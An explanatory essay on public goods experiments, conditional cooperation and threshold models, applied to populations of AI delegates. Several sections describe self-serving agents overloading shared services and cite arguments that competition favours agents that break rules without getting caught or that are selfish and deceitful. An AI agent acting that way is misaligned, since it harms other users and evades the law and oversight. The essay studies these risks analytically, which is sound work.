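# How free riders erode cooperation in public goods experiments, and what this predicts for populations of AI agents

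## The public goods game and the argument from it to AI agents

A public goods game is a laboratory experiment in which each player receives some money, usually as tokens, and decides how much to keep and how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among the players, including those who put nothing in. The group earns most if everybody contributes everything, but each player earns more by keeping their own money. Social scientists call this conflict between private gain and the good of the group a social dilemma.

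People in these experiments contribute much more than a theory of pure selfishness predicts, but their contributions usually fall when the game runs for several rounds. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) proposed an explanation: many people give if others give, some give nothing whatever others do, and the willing givers cut back once they find that others are free riding. Camerer and Fehr argue more generally, in *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?*, that a self-regarding minority can make a whole group uncooperative if its conduct gives the majority a reason to imitate it, and that a minority can also move a group towards cooperation.

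The same reasoning may apply to AI agents, which are programs that act for a user with little supervision. If these agents, or the people who instruct them, respond to one another the way players in the experiments do, a few agents that serve only their own users could erode cooperation among many others.

### The game in numbers

In the version that Fischbacher and his colleagues used, there are four players with 20 tokens each, and every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four. If g stands for a player's contribution, player i earns

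20 − gᵢ + 0.4 × (g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄)

The 0.4 is the marginal per-capita return (MPCR), the amount a player gets back from each token he or she contributes. The contributor therefore loses 0.6 tokens for each one given, but all four players receive 0.4, so the group turns one token into 1.6. Any game with this kind of formula is a social dilemma as long as the MPCR is below 1 and above 1 divided by the number of players, which here is 0.25.

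If all four players contribute everything, the pot holds 80 tokens and each player earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If one player keeps everything while the other three contribute everything, the pot holds 60 tokens and pays each player 24, so the three contributors earn 24 each and the free rider earns 20 + 24 = 44. The table shows the cases in between.

| Players who keep everything | Each contributor earns | Each keeper earns | Group total |
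|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 1 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 3 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 4 | – | 20 | 80 |

In every row, a player who switches from giving everything to giving nothing gains 12 tokens, and the other three lose 8 each. A player who cares only about money will therefore contribute nothing, whatever they expect the others to do. Within any group, a keeper also ends up 20 tokens ahead of a contributor, because both receive the same share of the pot but only the contributor gave up 20 tokens.

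With one keeper in the group (second row), contributors earn 24, more than the 20 they would have if nobody gave anything. With two keepers (third row), they earn 16, which is less than they would have if nobody gave.

Group size matters too. If the experimenter still multiplied the pot by 1.6 but put 100 players in the group, the MPCR would drop from 0.4 to 0.016, and a player who gave all 20 tokens would get back about a third of a token from that contribution.

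### Free riders, conditional cooperators and unraveling

To find out what kinds of players there are, Fischbacher and colleagues had each participant fill in a contribution schedule, stating how much they would give for every possible average contribution of the other three players, from 0 to 20 tokens. Free riders contribute nothing whatever the others do, so their schedules have 21 zeros. Conditional cooperators give more when the others give more. Of the 44 students in Zurich, about half were conditional cooperators and about 30 percent were free riders. Some conditional cooperators match the others' average exactly, but most are imperfect conditional cooperators, who give somewhat less.

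The types describe dispositions, which one round of play does not always reveal. A conditional cooperator who expects the others to give nothing will also give nothing, and in that round looks like a free rider. A separate word, defector, is useful for anyone who is not cooperating at the moment, whatever the reason.

Unraveling is a chain in which each withdrawal from cooperation prompts the next. For example, suppose a group has one free rider and three conditional cooperators, who each give 20 tokens in the first round and afterwards give exactly what the other three players gave on average in the round before. In round two, each conditional cooperator has seen contributions of 20, 20 and 0, and so gives 13.3. They each give 8.9 in round three, 5.9 in round four, and about half a token by round ten. The free rider keeps all 20 tokens in every round, so most of the decline comes from conditional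 cooperators reacting to one another's cuts. This is complete unraveling, where in the end nobody is left cooperating. The free rider also loses, earning 44 tokens in the first round but only about 20 by the end.

Contributions stop falling before they reach zero if one of the three conditional cooperators is replaced by a person who gives 20 tokens in every round, whatever the others do. The remaining two each go from 20 tokens to 13.3, 11.1 and 10.4 in successive rounds, and eventually settle at 10. The pot then holds half of what it could. Unraveling is partial when it stops with some cooperation left, as it does here.

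Contributions can decline even without free riders. If four imperfect conditional cooperators each gave 20 tokens in the first round and then nine-tenths of the others' previous average, their contributions would fall below 10 tokens each by the eighth round.

### The argument about AI agents

An AI delegate is an AI agent that makes choices on behalf of one user or organisation. A self-serving agent is a delegate that pursues its own user's gain at the expense of the group. A user who means no harm may still end up with a self-serving agent by asking only for the fastest or cheapest result.

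1. In a population of AI delegates that mostly cooperate, some users deploy self-serving agents.
2. The other agents, or the users who instruct them, cooperate only if enough others do.
3. These agents or users observe the defection, either directly or through its effect on their own results.
4. They respond by withdrawing their own cooperation.
5. Each withdrawal is one more defection for the rest to observe, and so prompts further withdrawals.

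The conclusion is that a minority of self-serving agents could make a cooperative population partly or wholly self-serving. The second premise extends conditional cooperation from people to AI delegates, and it can hold in more than one way. An agent might itself react to what other agents do, or it might follow a fixed policy while its user watches the results and rewrites the instructions. Whether cooperation unravels completely or only partially depends on how strong the fifth premise is.

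An example from *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates these steps. Many AI assistants, each working for a different user, share an online service that is rate-limited, meaning it slows requests down when too many arrive. Each assistant can either send requests as fast as its user could want or hold back to keep the service quick for everyone. Holding back corresponds to contributing in the public goods game, because the assistant's own user takes the whole loss while all users share the benefit.

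Suppose one firm tells its assistant to check fares every second. The service slows a little. Other users notice only that their bookings take longer, and some tell their assistants to send each request several times to make sure it gets through. That slows the service further, and users who had been content to wait begin to do the same. This might continue until everyone is flooding the service, or it might stop at the users who need it so rarely that they never bother to change anything.

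Two features of the example closely match the laboratory. First, the assistants are anonymous and cannot negotiate, so no one can single out the firm that started the trouble. The only possible response is to stop holding back, which hurts the considerate users as much as the inconsiderate one, just as a player in the basic public goods game can respond to a free rider only by giving less to everybody. Second, the assistants make decisions too quickly and too often for users to approve each one, so users choose a policy instead, and a withdrawal in the fourth premise will often be a change of policy.

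Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe much the same chain for shared resources in general. When one agent starts to take too much, they write, others often extract faster, and the resulting cascade uses up the resource sooner. They expect that AI systems without additional protections may repeat or even speed up this process.

A related worry is that competition selects against restrained AI. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI agents will meet the three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. He compares an agent that must never break the law with one instructed only not to get caught. The two will usually behave the same way, but the second has more options and will do better when breaking the law is advantageous,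 so companies that want to beat their rivals will adopt it. Hendrycks concludes that even if some developers build altruistic systems, other developers' less altruistic systems will outcompete them.

Hammond and colleagues are more tentative. They point out that developers and users replace agents according to how well they perform, and that this could favour traits such as selfishness, aggression and deceit, especially when people judge agents against one another, so that one agent's loss is another's gain.

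Unraveling and this kind of selection both reduce cooperation, but unraveling (premises two to five) requires someone to see a defection and respond to it, and selection does not. If three of the four players in the public goods game always contributed, the free rider would still earn 20 tokens more than each of them, and anyone who picked an agent by its earnings would pick the free rider's. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) shows selection working by itself in a very simple setting. Language-model agents answer arithmetic problems for pay, and new agents replace those that go bankrupt. The agents differ only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before any task, and new agents inherit nothing else. One market rewarded accuracy and the other rewarded short answers, and the two populations diverged. The paper calls this blind competition because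 no agent could strategise against the others.

The two processes can also happen at once. When a user sees a neighbour's self-serving agent earn more and copies its settings, the user is both responding to a defection and spreading the successful variant.

### Three meanings of "threshold"

Writers on the subject use "threshold" to mean at least three different things, and the number of self-serving agents it would take to erode cooperation depends on which one is meant.

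It can mean the share of defectors at which cooperation stops being an equilibrium, a state in which nobody would do better by changing only their own conduct. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) derives such a cutoff for people who meet in pairs and cannot tell what type they are facing. Selfish people always defect. Conditional cooperators get extra satisfaction, b, when both sides cooperate, so they cooperate if they think the other person is likely enough to cooperate.

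A two-player public goods game in which the pot again grows by a factor of 1.6 illustrates this. Each player earns 32 tokens if both contribute and 20 if neither does. If only one contributes, the contributor earns 16 and the other earns 36. Under Ao and Wu's formula, cooperation is then an equilibrium only if conditional cooperators make up at least 4/b of the population, where b is the extra value, in tokens, that they place on mutual cooperation. The population can therefore include up to 50 percent selfish people if b is 8, but only 20 percent if b is 5. Universal defection is an equilibrium at every mix of types, because someone who expects the other player to defect has no reason to cooperate.

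A second meaning is necessary because, where cooperation and universal defection are both equilibria, knowing that cooperation is possible does not settle whether a population that cooperates today will keep cooperating. The tipping share is the share of defectors above which a cooperating population can no longer stay cooperative. It counts everyone who is currently defecting, including conditional cooperators who have lapsed. Suppose the population above has a cutoff of one half and 30 percent of it is selfish. The other 70 percent can keep cooperating. If slightly more than 20 percent of the population then lapse, say after a faulty software update, fewer than half are still cooperating, and those who remain do better to stop too. Repairing the update may not bring cooperation back, because by then everybody expects defection. In the group of four players with three exact matchers, a single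 free rider was enough to tip everyone into defection.

A third meaning is the share of defectors at which the group's total payoff falls sharply. The linear public goods game has no such point if nobody reacts to free riders, because each one lowers the total by the same 12 tokens out of a possible 128. Sudden drops come from the reactions of others. A single free rider lowers the total by 9 percent if the other three keep contributing everything, but by more than a third if they all end up contributing nothing. Willis and colleagues tested strategies written by three language models and found that, for two of them, welfare in the public goods game collapsed when the share of agents with group-minded instructions was down to around 40 percent.

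The resource itself can also cause a sudden drop, even without any unraveling of cooperation. A service that copes with a certain load may fail at a slightly higher one, and a few heavy users can push it past its limit while everyone else keeps holding back. Willis and his co-authors mention a real case of overload in which AI crawlers, programs that collect training data from the web, competed to download from small code-hosting sites and accidentally knocked some of them offline.

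## Experiments on why contributions fall

The argument about AI agents relies on the claim that cooperators withdraw when others defect, which comes from one explanation of why contributions fall in the laboratory. A serious rival explanation is that most participants simply want to earn money, misjudge the game at first, and give less as they learn that giving reduces their earnings. Both explanations predict that contributions start fairly high and then drop, so results from the ordinary game cannot show which is correct.

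### Getting honest contribution schedules

A person loses nothing by claiming in a questionnaire that they would match other people's generosity. Fischbacher and colleagues therefore made the contribution schedule affect what participants earn. Each participant chooses a plain contribution, without knowing what anyone else will do, and also fills in the schedule. When everyone has finished, a random draw picks one player in each group of four whose schedule counts, while the other three make the plain contributions they chose.

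Suppose those three gave 5, 9 and 13 tokens, an average of 9. The fourth player then contributes the amount his or her schedule lists for that average. If the amount is 6, the pot holds 33 tokens and the fourth player earns 20 − 6 + 0.4 × 33 = 27.2. The player would have earned 30.8 by listing 0 instead.

The entry cannot influence the other players, who have already chosen, and nobody has a reputation to build because the game ends there. A player who would rather keep everything in that situation loses 3.6 tokens by writing 6, and a player who wants to give 6 does worse by their own preferences with any other entry. The same is true of every entry, since any of them may be the one that counts.

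This makes it costly for participants to misreport how much they want to give, but it doesn't check whether their wishes rest on a correct understanding of the game. A participant who mistakenly believes that giving pays better when others give a lot will also honestly fill in a schedule that rises with others' contributions.

The original experiment had only 44 participants, but many researchers have since repeated it. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, collected more than 7,000 individual observations from 17 replications and applied one refined set of definitions to them all, because the studies had not all defined the types in the same way. Conditional cooperation was the most common pattern, and free riding was frequent. According to Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods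 games*, experiments typically report about 50 to 55 percent conditional cooperators and 20 to 30 percent free riders. The remaining types vary more from place to place. Herrmann and Thöni (2009) ran the experiment of Fischbacher and colleagues in Russia and found a comparable share of conditional cooperators but a different mix of the other types.

Very few people in Thöni and Volk's data give a fixed positive amount whatever the others do. In the earlier example of a group with one free rider, a single member who always gave 20 tokens stopped the unraveling halfway, but real groups will seldom contain such a person.

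### Ten rounds with known schedules

A schedule describes one decision, so *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Good Experiments* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) tested whether schedules explain what happens over time by having the same people fill in a schedule and play ten rounds. The 140 participants were students in Zurich, none of them in economics. They played the same game as in the original experiment and had to answer ten control questions about it correctly before they could begin.

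A computer reshuffled the groups before every round. This removes most of the strategic reason for giving, because a generous participant will probably face different people in the next round. In each round, participants stated their belief, meaning the average contribution they expected from the other three, and earned a small bonus if the guess was close. They then learned the total in their group's pot. Half the sessions started with the schedules and half with the ten rounds.

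By their schedules, 55 percent of the participants were conditional cooperators and 23 percent were free riders. Another 12 percent were "triangle contributors", whose contributions rise with those of the others up to a point and then fall. The last 10 percent fitted no pattern. Contributions started at about 8 tokens on average and fell in all six sessions, by roughly 0.64 tokens per round. Participants also came to expect less from the others, and they nearly always gave less than they expected the others to give.

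Two things could be behind the fall. Players might become more pessimistic from round to round, or they might respond to steady expectations by giving too little to sustain them. Fischbacher and Gächter estimated each part separately. For beliefs, they found

new belief = 0.415 × others' last contribution + 0.569 × own last belief + 0.118

Real participants lower their expectations of one another more slowly than players with naive beliefs, who expect the others to repeat exactly what they just did. A participant who expected 10 tokens and then saw the others give 6 would expect 8.3 in the next round, while a player with naive beliefs would expect 6.

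The schedules helped predict contributions, but the predictions were too low. Excluding participants who fitted no pattern, people gave roughly a weighted average of the amount in their schedule and the amount they expected from others, and the weights shifted towards the schedule during the game. For example, if someone expects 10 tokens from the others and their schedule lists a contribution of 4 in that case, the estimates for the first five rounds imply that they would give about 7.2 tokens. The estimates for the last five rounds imply about 6.1. Fischbacher and Gächter mention the possible explanation that people give extra early on in the hope of raising everybody's expectations.

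They then simulated the ten rounds, replacing real behaviour with idealised behaviour one part at a time. Simulated players could contribute exactly what they expected others to contribute, follow the real participants' schedules, or all follow the average schedule. Their beliefs could be naive or follow the estimated equation.

| How players contribute | Naive beliefs | Estimated beliefs |
|---|---|---|
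| Match their belief perfectly | Stable at 8 tokens | Stable |
| Follow the individual schedules | Fall much faster than in the experiment | Follow the experiment closely |
| All share the average schedule | Fall about as fast, then level off | Close to the experiment until the last rounds, then level off |

The top row shows that beliefs do not cause the decline. If everybody matched perfectly, the estimated equation would turn an expectation of 8 tokens into 0.984 × 8 + 0.118 = 7.99, which is almost no change. Beliefs fall in the experiment because contributions fall first. They do affect how quickly contributions fall, because people who hold on to their old expectations for a while also keep contributing for a while.

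### Imperfect matching and the role of free riders

The average schedule in the last row of the table is

own contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × others' average

If players hold naive beliefs and all start at 8 tokens, each gives 0.956 + 0.425 × 8 = 4.4 in the second round. Contributions then fall to 2.8, 2.1 and 1.9, and settle near 1.7, the level at which a player with this schedule gives the same amount as the others. More than four fifths of the decline happens in the first three steps, and no player in this simulation ever free rides.

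Fischbacher and Gächter argue that contributions fall because most people want to give somewhat less than others do, and that the presence of free riders "just speeds up the decline". This corrects the usual explanation, that free riders disappoint the cooperators, who then stop giving. Toward the end of the ten rounds, all types behave much like free riders, although only a minority set out to keep everything.

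The calculation with the average schedule does not quite prove this by itself, because the average includes the free riders' zeros. A large population in which 42.5 percent matched exactly and everybody else always gave 1.7 tokens would follow the same path of 8, 4.4 and 2.8. When schedules are straight lines and everybody reacts to the last average, the next average depends only on the average schedule. That is probably much of why giving everyone the same schedule changed so little in the simulations.

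A better check is to remove the free riders from the average. They were the 32 of 140 participants whose schedules were all zeros. Without them, the average becomes about 1.24 + 0.55 × others' average, and a group that starts at 8 tokens falls to 5.6, 4.4, 3.6 and 3.2 before settling near 2.8. Contributions therefore still fall by about two thirds without free riders, but more slowly and to a higher level. Some of the remaining decline comes from triangle contributors and people who fitted no pattern, who are still in this average.

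The size of the correction depends on how many people match exactly. Only 13 of the 140 participants had a schedule that followed the others' average one for one. A less strict classification by Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022) puts 38.8 percent of participants in a group that matches exactly or almost exactly. If that figure is closer to the truth, the average schedule is low mainly because of the other 60 percent, and free riders account for more of the decline than we would conclude by assuming that everyone matches imperfectly to the same degree.

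### What happens after a restart

In *Why Free Ride*, Andreoni (1988) restarted a game after it had ended, and contributions recovered. Fischbacher and Gächter consider this inconsistent with a pure learning account, in which people who have learned that keeping tokens pays should go on keeping them. In *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments* (1995), Andreoni himself attributed the decline in contributions to frustrated kindness.

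Conditional cooperation fits the restart better, but only if the announcement of a fresh start raises expectations directly, perhaps because each player assumes that the others will also see it as a second chance. The belief equation contains only past contributions and past beliefs, so without this effect it predicts that a disappointed group will carry its low expectations into the new game.

The same pattern appears outside the laboratory and over much longer periods. Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026), in *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, followed 1,589 groups of borrowers in Sierra Leone for up to five years. A group usually has five members who take out a loan together, and if they do not repay it in full, they all lose access to further credit. During a loan, the share of the monthly instalment that a group paid within 30 days fell by an average of 0.64 percentage points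 each month. When the same group began a new loan, the share rose by 4.24 points.

The lender refuses new loans to groups that repay badly, which could by itself make repayment look better on later loans. But the comparison uses only groups that went on to the next loan, and the decline and recovery also appear among the 197 groups that received five loans. Sabin and his colleagues argue that learning cannot explain the pattern, because repayment kept recovering and then falling again among people who had known the rules and one another for years. There was also no known last loan before which defecting would have been profitable.

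Their own explanation is that motivation and effort wear off. Before each new loan, staff remind members of their responsibilities, and this works for a time. Repayment then falls faster after each restart, as though the reminders were becoming less effective. In 73 interviews with clients and staff, borrowers said fellow members had grown relaxed or tired of paying.

In group lending, unlike in the public goods game, the benefit arrives only if the group's payments reach the full amount, so a member whose payment makes the difference has a selfish reason to pay. Members also know one another and can shame those who fall behind. These differences may explain why free riding was common in these groups but unraveling was rare. In 91.4 percent of the interviewed groups, at least one member had at some time left part of the burden to the rest. An escalating chain of defections occurred in only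 8.6 percent, and in 2.9 percent every member eventually stopped paying.

### The case for confusion

If the other players are computers, a contribution benefits no other person, so neither kindness nor fairness gives a reason to make one. *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (Houser and Kurzban, 2002) used computer partners to separate confusion from kindness. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) combined computer partners with the contribution schedule. About half of their participants still behaved as conditional cooperators, much as in the original experiment with people. These participants were more likely than the free riders to misunderstand the game.

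One objection to experiments with computer players is that participants may wonder who really collects the money. *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?* avoids this problem by keeping all the players human and varying what participants base their contributions on. In the standard version, participants fill in a schedule of how much they would give for each average contribution their group might choose. In other versions, the schedule is based on the choices of people outside the group, or on contributions that a computer assigns to the other members at random. In the last version, it is based on random numbers that have no bearing on anybody's contribution or earnings. About two in five participants still gave more when these numbers were higher.

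The study concludes from such comparisons that at least 40 percent of conditional cooperation comes from confusion, anchoring (letting an irrelevant number pull a decision towards it) and other residual factors. Most of the rest comes from a dislike of unequal earnings, and some from conformity. Very little comes from reciprocity, the wish to repay kindness with kindness. This fits poorly with the common view that cooperators give less to retaliate against free riders, since people who dislike inequality may give less simply to avoid earning less than others.

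While those experiments concern the schedules, Burton-Chellew and Guérin studied the decline in contributions itself, changing only what people saw between rounds. They put 616 students in Lausanne into fixed groups of four for nine rounds, with the same payoffs as in the Zurich experiments. Depending on the group, students saw what their group's members had contributed, their own earnings, both, or neither.

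| Shown after each round | Number of groups | Average fall per round (percentage points of the 20 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 | about 1.0 |
| Others' contributions | 53 | 1.9 |
| Own earnings | 40 | 3.6 |
| Both | 40 | about 3.4 |

Contributions fell from 49 to 18 percent of the tokens when people saw their own earnings, but only from 47 to 29 percent when they saw what the others gave. The most informative comparison is between the second and fourth rows. A player who knows the others' average and understands the formula can work out his or her own earnings, so showing the earnings as well adds no information and should not have affected people who already understood the game. But it made contributions fall about 1.5 points faster per round.

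The participants' other answers suggest that many did not understand the game. Before the main game, 82 percent contributed something to a pot they shared with computers, and the average contribution was 41 percent of a player's tokens. After the nine rounds, the average was still between 27 and 35 percent, depending on what participants had seen during those rounds. Burton-Chellew and Guérin also asked whether a player who wants to earn as much as possible in a single round should take the others' contributions into account. Only 25 percent correctly said no, although a player loses 0.6 tokens for each token contributed, whatever the others do.

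Fifty-three percent said yes to that question. The proportions of "yes" and "no" are close to the usual shares of conditional cooperators and free riders, so Burton-Chellew and Guérin suggest that these types may only reflect how well people understand the game. They think a conditional cooperator is often a self-interested person who believes the game rewards contributing when others do, as many everyday situations would. When asked about their motives, 54 percent of people said they had wanted to make as much money as possible for themselves, and 28 percent said they had wanted to avoid unequal outcomes.

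In one version of the experiment, participants do not know that they are playing a game, so they cannot be reacting to free riders. In the design of *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, they choose amounts and receive payments that follow the public goods formula, while virtual players make random choices. According to Burton-Chellew and Guérin, black-box experiments have produced declines in contributions similar to those in the ordinary game.

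### Replies and the state of the dispute

Wang and colleagues answered the 2016 experiment in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*. They gave participants a quiz about the incentives and required them to answer every question correctly before continuing. By their measure, only 2.5 percent of participants in one study and 4 percent in the other then misunderstood the game. In *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) replied that 74 percent of participants in the second study still gave the wrong answer to the comprehension question from 2016. Contributions to computer partners still rose with the amount the computers gave.

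Both sets of figures can be right, because they measure different kinds of understanding. A participant can learn to calculate everyone's earnings for a given set of contributions and still not notice that giving nothing always pays best. Studies that ask people whether they understood have the same problem, because people who are wrong about the best strategy usually think they understand it. In the one-shot experiments of *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, only 2.8 percent of participants said they had not fully understood the task, and leaving them out did not change the results.

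The evidence for learning also has gaps. Contributions fell even in groups that never saw their earnings, which Burton-Chellew and Guérin can explain only by suggesting that people used the time to think or reread the instructions. They call the effect of seeing others' contributions negligible because contributions did not fall significantly faster than with no information. But the estimated difference was 0.9 points per round, and the 95 percent confidence interval includes an effect of about 2 points. Only 21 groups played with no information, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate amount of conditional cooperation.

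Seeing their earnings might discourage players as well as teach them the rules. A player who gave 20 tokens and sees that only 12 came back may feel more let down than one who sees only the group's average. That would speed up the decline even among people who understood the game. The answers about motives are also hard to interpret because the researchers asked after the last round, when many people who had hoped for cooperation may already have given up on it.

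If schedules reflect mistakes, experience should change them. Fischbacher and Gächter found that people who had just played ten rounds filled in schedules very much like those of people who had not yet played. However, Burton-Chellew and Guérin cite Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020), who found that conditional cooperation does weaken with experience. Fischbacher and Gächter asked participants for their beliefs about others' contributions because they needed the answers for their model. Burton-Chellew and Guérin left the question out because it may prompt people to think about matching others when they otherwise would not.

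Confusion clearly accounts for a sizeable part of what looks like conditional cooperation, since many people "cooperate" with computers and with random numbers. It is much less clear that confusion accounts for all of it, because the schedules still became steeper when real contributions and real inequality were at stake, and learning alone does not easily explain the effects of restarts. The simulations by Fischbacher and Gächter do not settle how much is confusion, because they use the schedules as inputs. They show that schedules like these produce the decline, whether people fill them in from a sense of fairness or from a mistaken idea of what pays.

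### Agents that understand the game from the start

The two accounts part ways for an agent that knows from the first round that each token it gives costs its user 0.6 tokens.

If contributions fall because of imperfect matching, this knowledge does not protect agents. Agents that each give somewhat less than the others would drive contributions down even if none of them were self-serving. Contributions could also fall faster than they do among people. People's beliefs about what others will give lag behind what others actually give, which slows the decline. Agents that expected each round to repeat the last would behave like the simulated players with naive beliefs, whose contributions nearly halved after one round.

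Agents that matched others' contributions exactly could sustain cooperation indefinitely among themselves, but a few free riders would start a decline. If 10 percent of a large population gave nothing and the other 90 percent always gave the previous round's average, contributions would fall by a tenth every round and by more than half in seven rounds. The argument that a minority can undermine cooperation in a mostly cooperative group therefore applies most strongly to exact matchers, because cooperation among imperfect matchers would erode even without free riders, who would only speed up the decline.

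If confusion and learning explain the decline, the human experiments are much less useful for predicting how a population of AI agents would behave. A self-interested agent that understood the game would give nothing in the first round, so its contributions could not fall. An agent instructed to help the group would not be giving by mistake, so it would keep giving as it learned more about the game. Contributions would differ between agents according to their instructions but stay steady from round to round.

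The users might still learn, however. A person who does not understand how a shared service works can try different settings for an agent and keep the ones that bring better results, much as participants with a black box find out which amounts earn more. Cooperation would then decline even though no agent had reacted to another and no user had noticed a defection. This decline does not depend on the premise, in the first section's argument, that cooperation depends on what others do, and it is closer to selection by earnings than to unraveling.

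The fatigue that Sabin and colleagues describe seems the least likely to carry over to the agents themselves, because a program with a fixed policy does not get tired of contributing. But where an agent's cooperative instructions have to be renewed from time to time, the people renewing them could get tired of doing so.

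## Theory of how many defectors it takes

Suppose that a share f of a large population never contributes and that everyone else contributes conditionally. How large f must be to end cooperation depends on the condition. If people scale their contributions to the average contribution, there is no threshold. Any share of free riders reduces cooperation, and a larger share reduces it further or faster. If people instead contribute only while enough others do, a small increase in f can turn a very small loss of cooperation into a total loss.

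### Matching the average

Exact matchers give whatever the average player gave in the round before. If that average was c tokens and a share f of the players are free riders, the matchers give c and the free riders give nothing, so the new average is (1 − f) × c. After t rounds the average has shrunk to (1 − f)ᵗ of its starting value, which approaches zero for any f above zero. The free riders' share affects only the speed of the decline, with contributions halving every ln 2 / −ln(1 − f) rounds.

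| Share of free riders | Rounds until contributions halve |
|---|---|
| 1% | 69 |
| 5% | 13.5 |
| 10% | 6.6 |
| 25% | 2.4 |
| 50% | 1 |

With 1 percent free riders, contributions would fall by less than a tenth over a ten-round experiment, so an observer could easily think the population was stable.

These matchers expect each round to repeat the last, but Fischbacher and Gächter's belief equation implies that people move only about 42 percent of the way from their old expectation to the latest average. If exact matchers did the same, the average would still end at zero, but more slowly. It would be multiplied by 1 − 0.42f each round, so with 10 percent free riders it would halve in about 16 rounds instead of 6.6.

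The end point changes if some people always give. Let a share u of the population contribute all 20 tokens in every round. The average then settles at

20 × u / (u + f)

If 5 percent of people always give and 10 percent never do, the final level is 6.7 tokens. The matchers, who make up the other 85 percent, don't affect this level because they only pass on the influence of the two fixed groups. Since people who always give are rare, free riders will usually outnumber them.

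Imperfect matchers who always give a little behave differently. If each of them gives a + k × c, the population average becomes (1 − f) × (a + k × c), and it comes to rest at

(1 − f) × a / (1 − (1 − f) × k)

If we take a and k from the average Zurich schedule excluding free riders, 1.24 + 0.55 × others' average, contributions settle at 2.8 tokens with no free riders, 2.2 with 10 percent, 1.8 with 20 percent and 0.9 with 50 percent. Contributions fall gradually as the share of free riders grows, without a sharp drop at any point.

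The loss is steeper when people match others' contributions more closely. If willing players each gave 0.5 tokens plus 0.95 times the others' average, they would sustain 10 tokens among themselves, but 5 percent free riders would lower the group average to 4.9 and 10 percent would lower it to 3.1. A small minority can therefore cause most of the loss, even though there is no share of free riders at which cooperation suddenly collapses.

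### Carrying on while enough others do

Some forms of cooperation are all-or-nothing. A worker either strikes or doesn't, and may be willing to strike only if enough colleagues do. Schelling studied such binary choices in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). He opens with ice hockey players who would not individually choose to wear helmets, partly because many believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage.

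In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gives each person a threshold, which is the proportion of the group they must see acting before they join in. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs for that person. His main example is a riot, but he means the model to apply also to strikes, voting, migration and leaving a boring lecture.

In Granovetter's example, 100 people are standing in a square. One of them will riot even if nobody else does, one will riot if one other person does, one needs two others, and so on up to a person who needs 99. The first person breaks a window, the next joins in, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If somebody who needs two other rioters takes the place of the person who needs one, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends there. Granovetter remarks that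 newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as a lone troublemaker among solid citizens, although the two crowds are almost identical.

Defection can spread in the same way. The instigator is a free rider, and the others are cooperators who tolerate a certain number of defectors before they defect too.

Schelling also covered the subject in his 1978 book, *Micromotives and Macrobehavior*. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, his main finding there was that a population may have several possible equilibria. Granovetter instead asked which equilibrium a population reaches if nobody has joined at the start, and found that a slight change in the group's make-up can change the outcome greatly.

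To calculate a tipping share, it helps to describe thresholds from the cooperator's side. A person's required share is the smallest proportion of the population that must be cooperating for that person to continue. If x is the share now cooperating and F(x) is the proportion of conditional cooperators who require x or less, the share cooperating in the next round is

(1 − f) × F(x)

Suppose required shares follow a normal distribution with a mean of 60 percent and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so about two thirds of the conditional cooperators require between 50 and 70 percent. Everyone except the free riders cooperates at the start.

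| Free riders | Share of the population still cooperating in the end | Cooperation collapses if it ever falls below |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 63% |
| 5% | 95% | 65% |
| 10% | 90% | 66% |
| 15% | 84% | 69% |
| 19% | 78% | 73% |
| 20% | almost 0% | – |

Cooperation collapses when free riders reach about 19.6 percent of the population. Just before that point, another 5 percent of the population have stopped cooperating because they required more cooperation from others than there was, so about a quarter of the population is defecting when cooperation collapses.

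The right-hand column shows how far cooperation can temporarily fall in a population that has not yet tipped and still recover. Without free riders, this margin is 37 points. With 10 percent free riders it is about 24 points, and with 19 percent it is less than 6. Up to 15 percent, free riders reduce total contributions by little more than what they themselves withhold, but they make the population much less able to recover from a disturbance.

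Just above the tipping share, cooperation collapses slowly at first. With 20 percent free riders, it starts at 80 percent and is still 74 percent ten rounds later. It then falls to 65 percent over the next six rounds and to almost nothing within three more. With 25 percent free riders, the collapse takes five rounds. An experiment that stopped after ten rounds could therefore miss a collapse that was already certain.

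Removing the free riders afterwards would not help, because about 63 percent of the population would have to start cooperating again at the same time.

Unraveling can also stop partway. Suppose 30 percent of a population cooperates unconditionally, and every other cooperator requires at least 70 percent of the population to cooperate. Everyone except the free riders keeps cooperating as long as free riders make up 30 percent or less. If free riders increase from 30 to 31 percent, only 69 percent are left cooperating, so all the conditional cooperators stop and cooperation falls to 30 percent. Adding more free riders has no further effect until they begin to replace the unconditional cooperators.

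### Why the average requirement is a poor guide

The tipping share of 19.6 percent depends on how much people differ in the level of cooperation they require from others. If everyone required exactly 60 percent of the population to cooperate, cooperation could survive with up to 40 percent free riders. That limit falls quickly as people's requirements vary more around the same average.

| Standard deviation of required shares (mean 60%) | Tipping share of free riders |
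|---|---|
| 0 points | 40% |
| 5 points | 28% |
| 10 points | 19.6% |
| 20 points | 5% |

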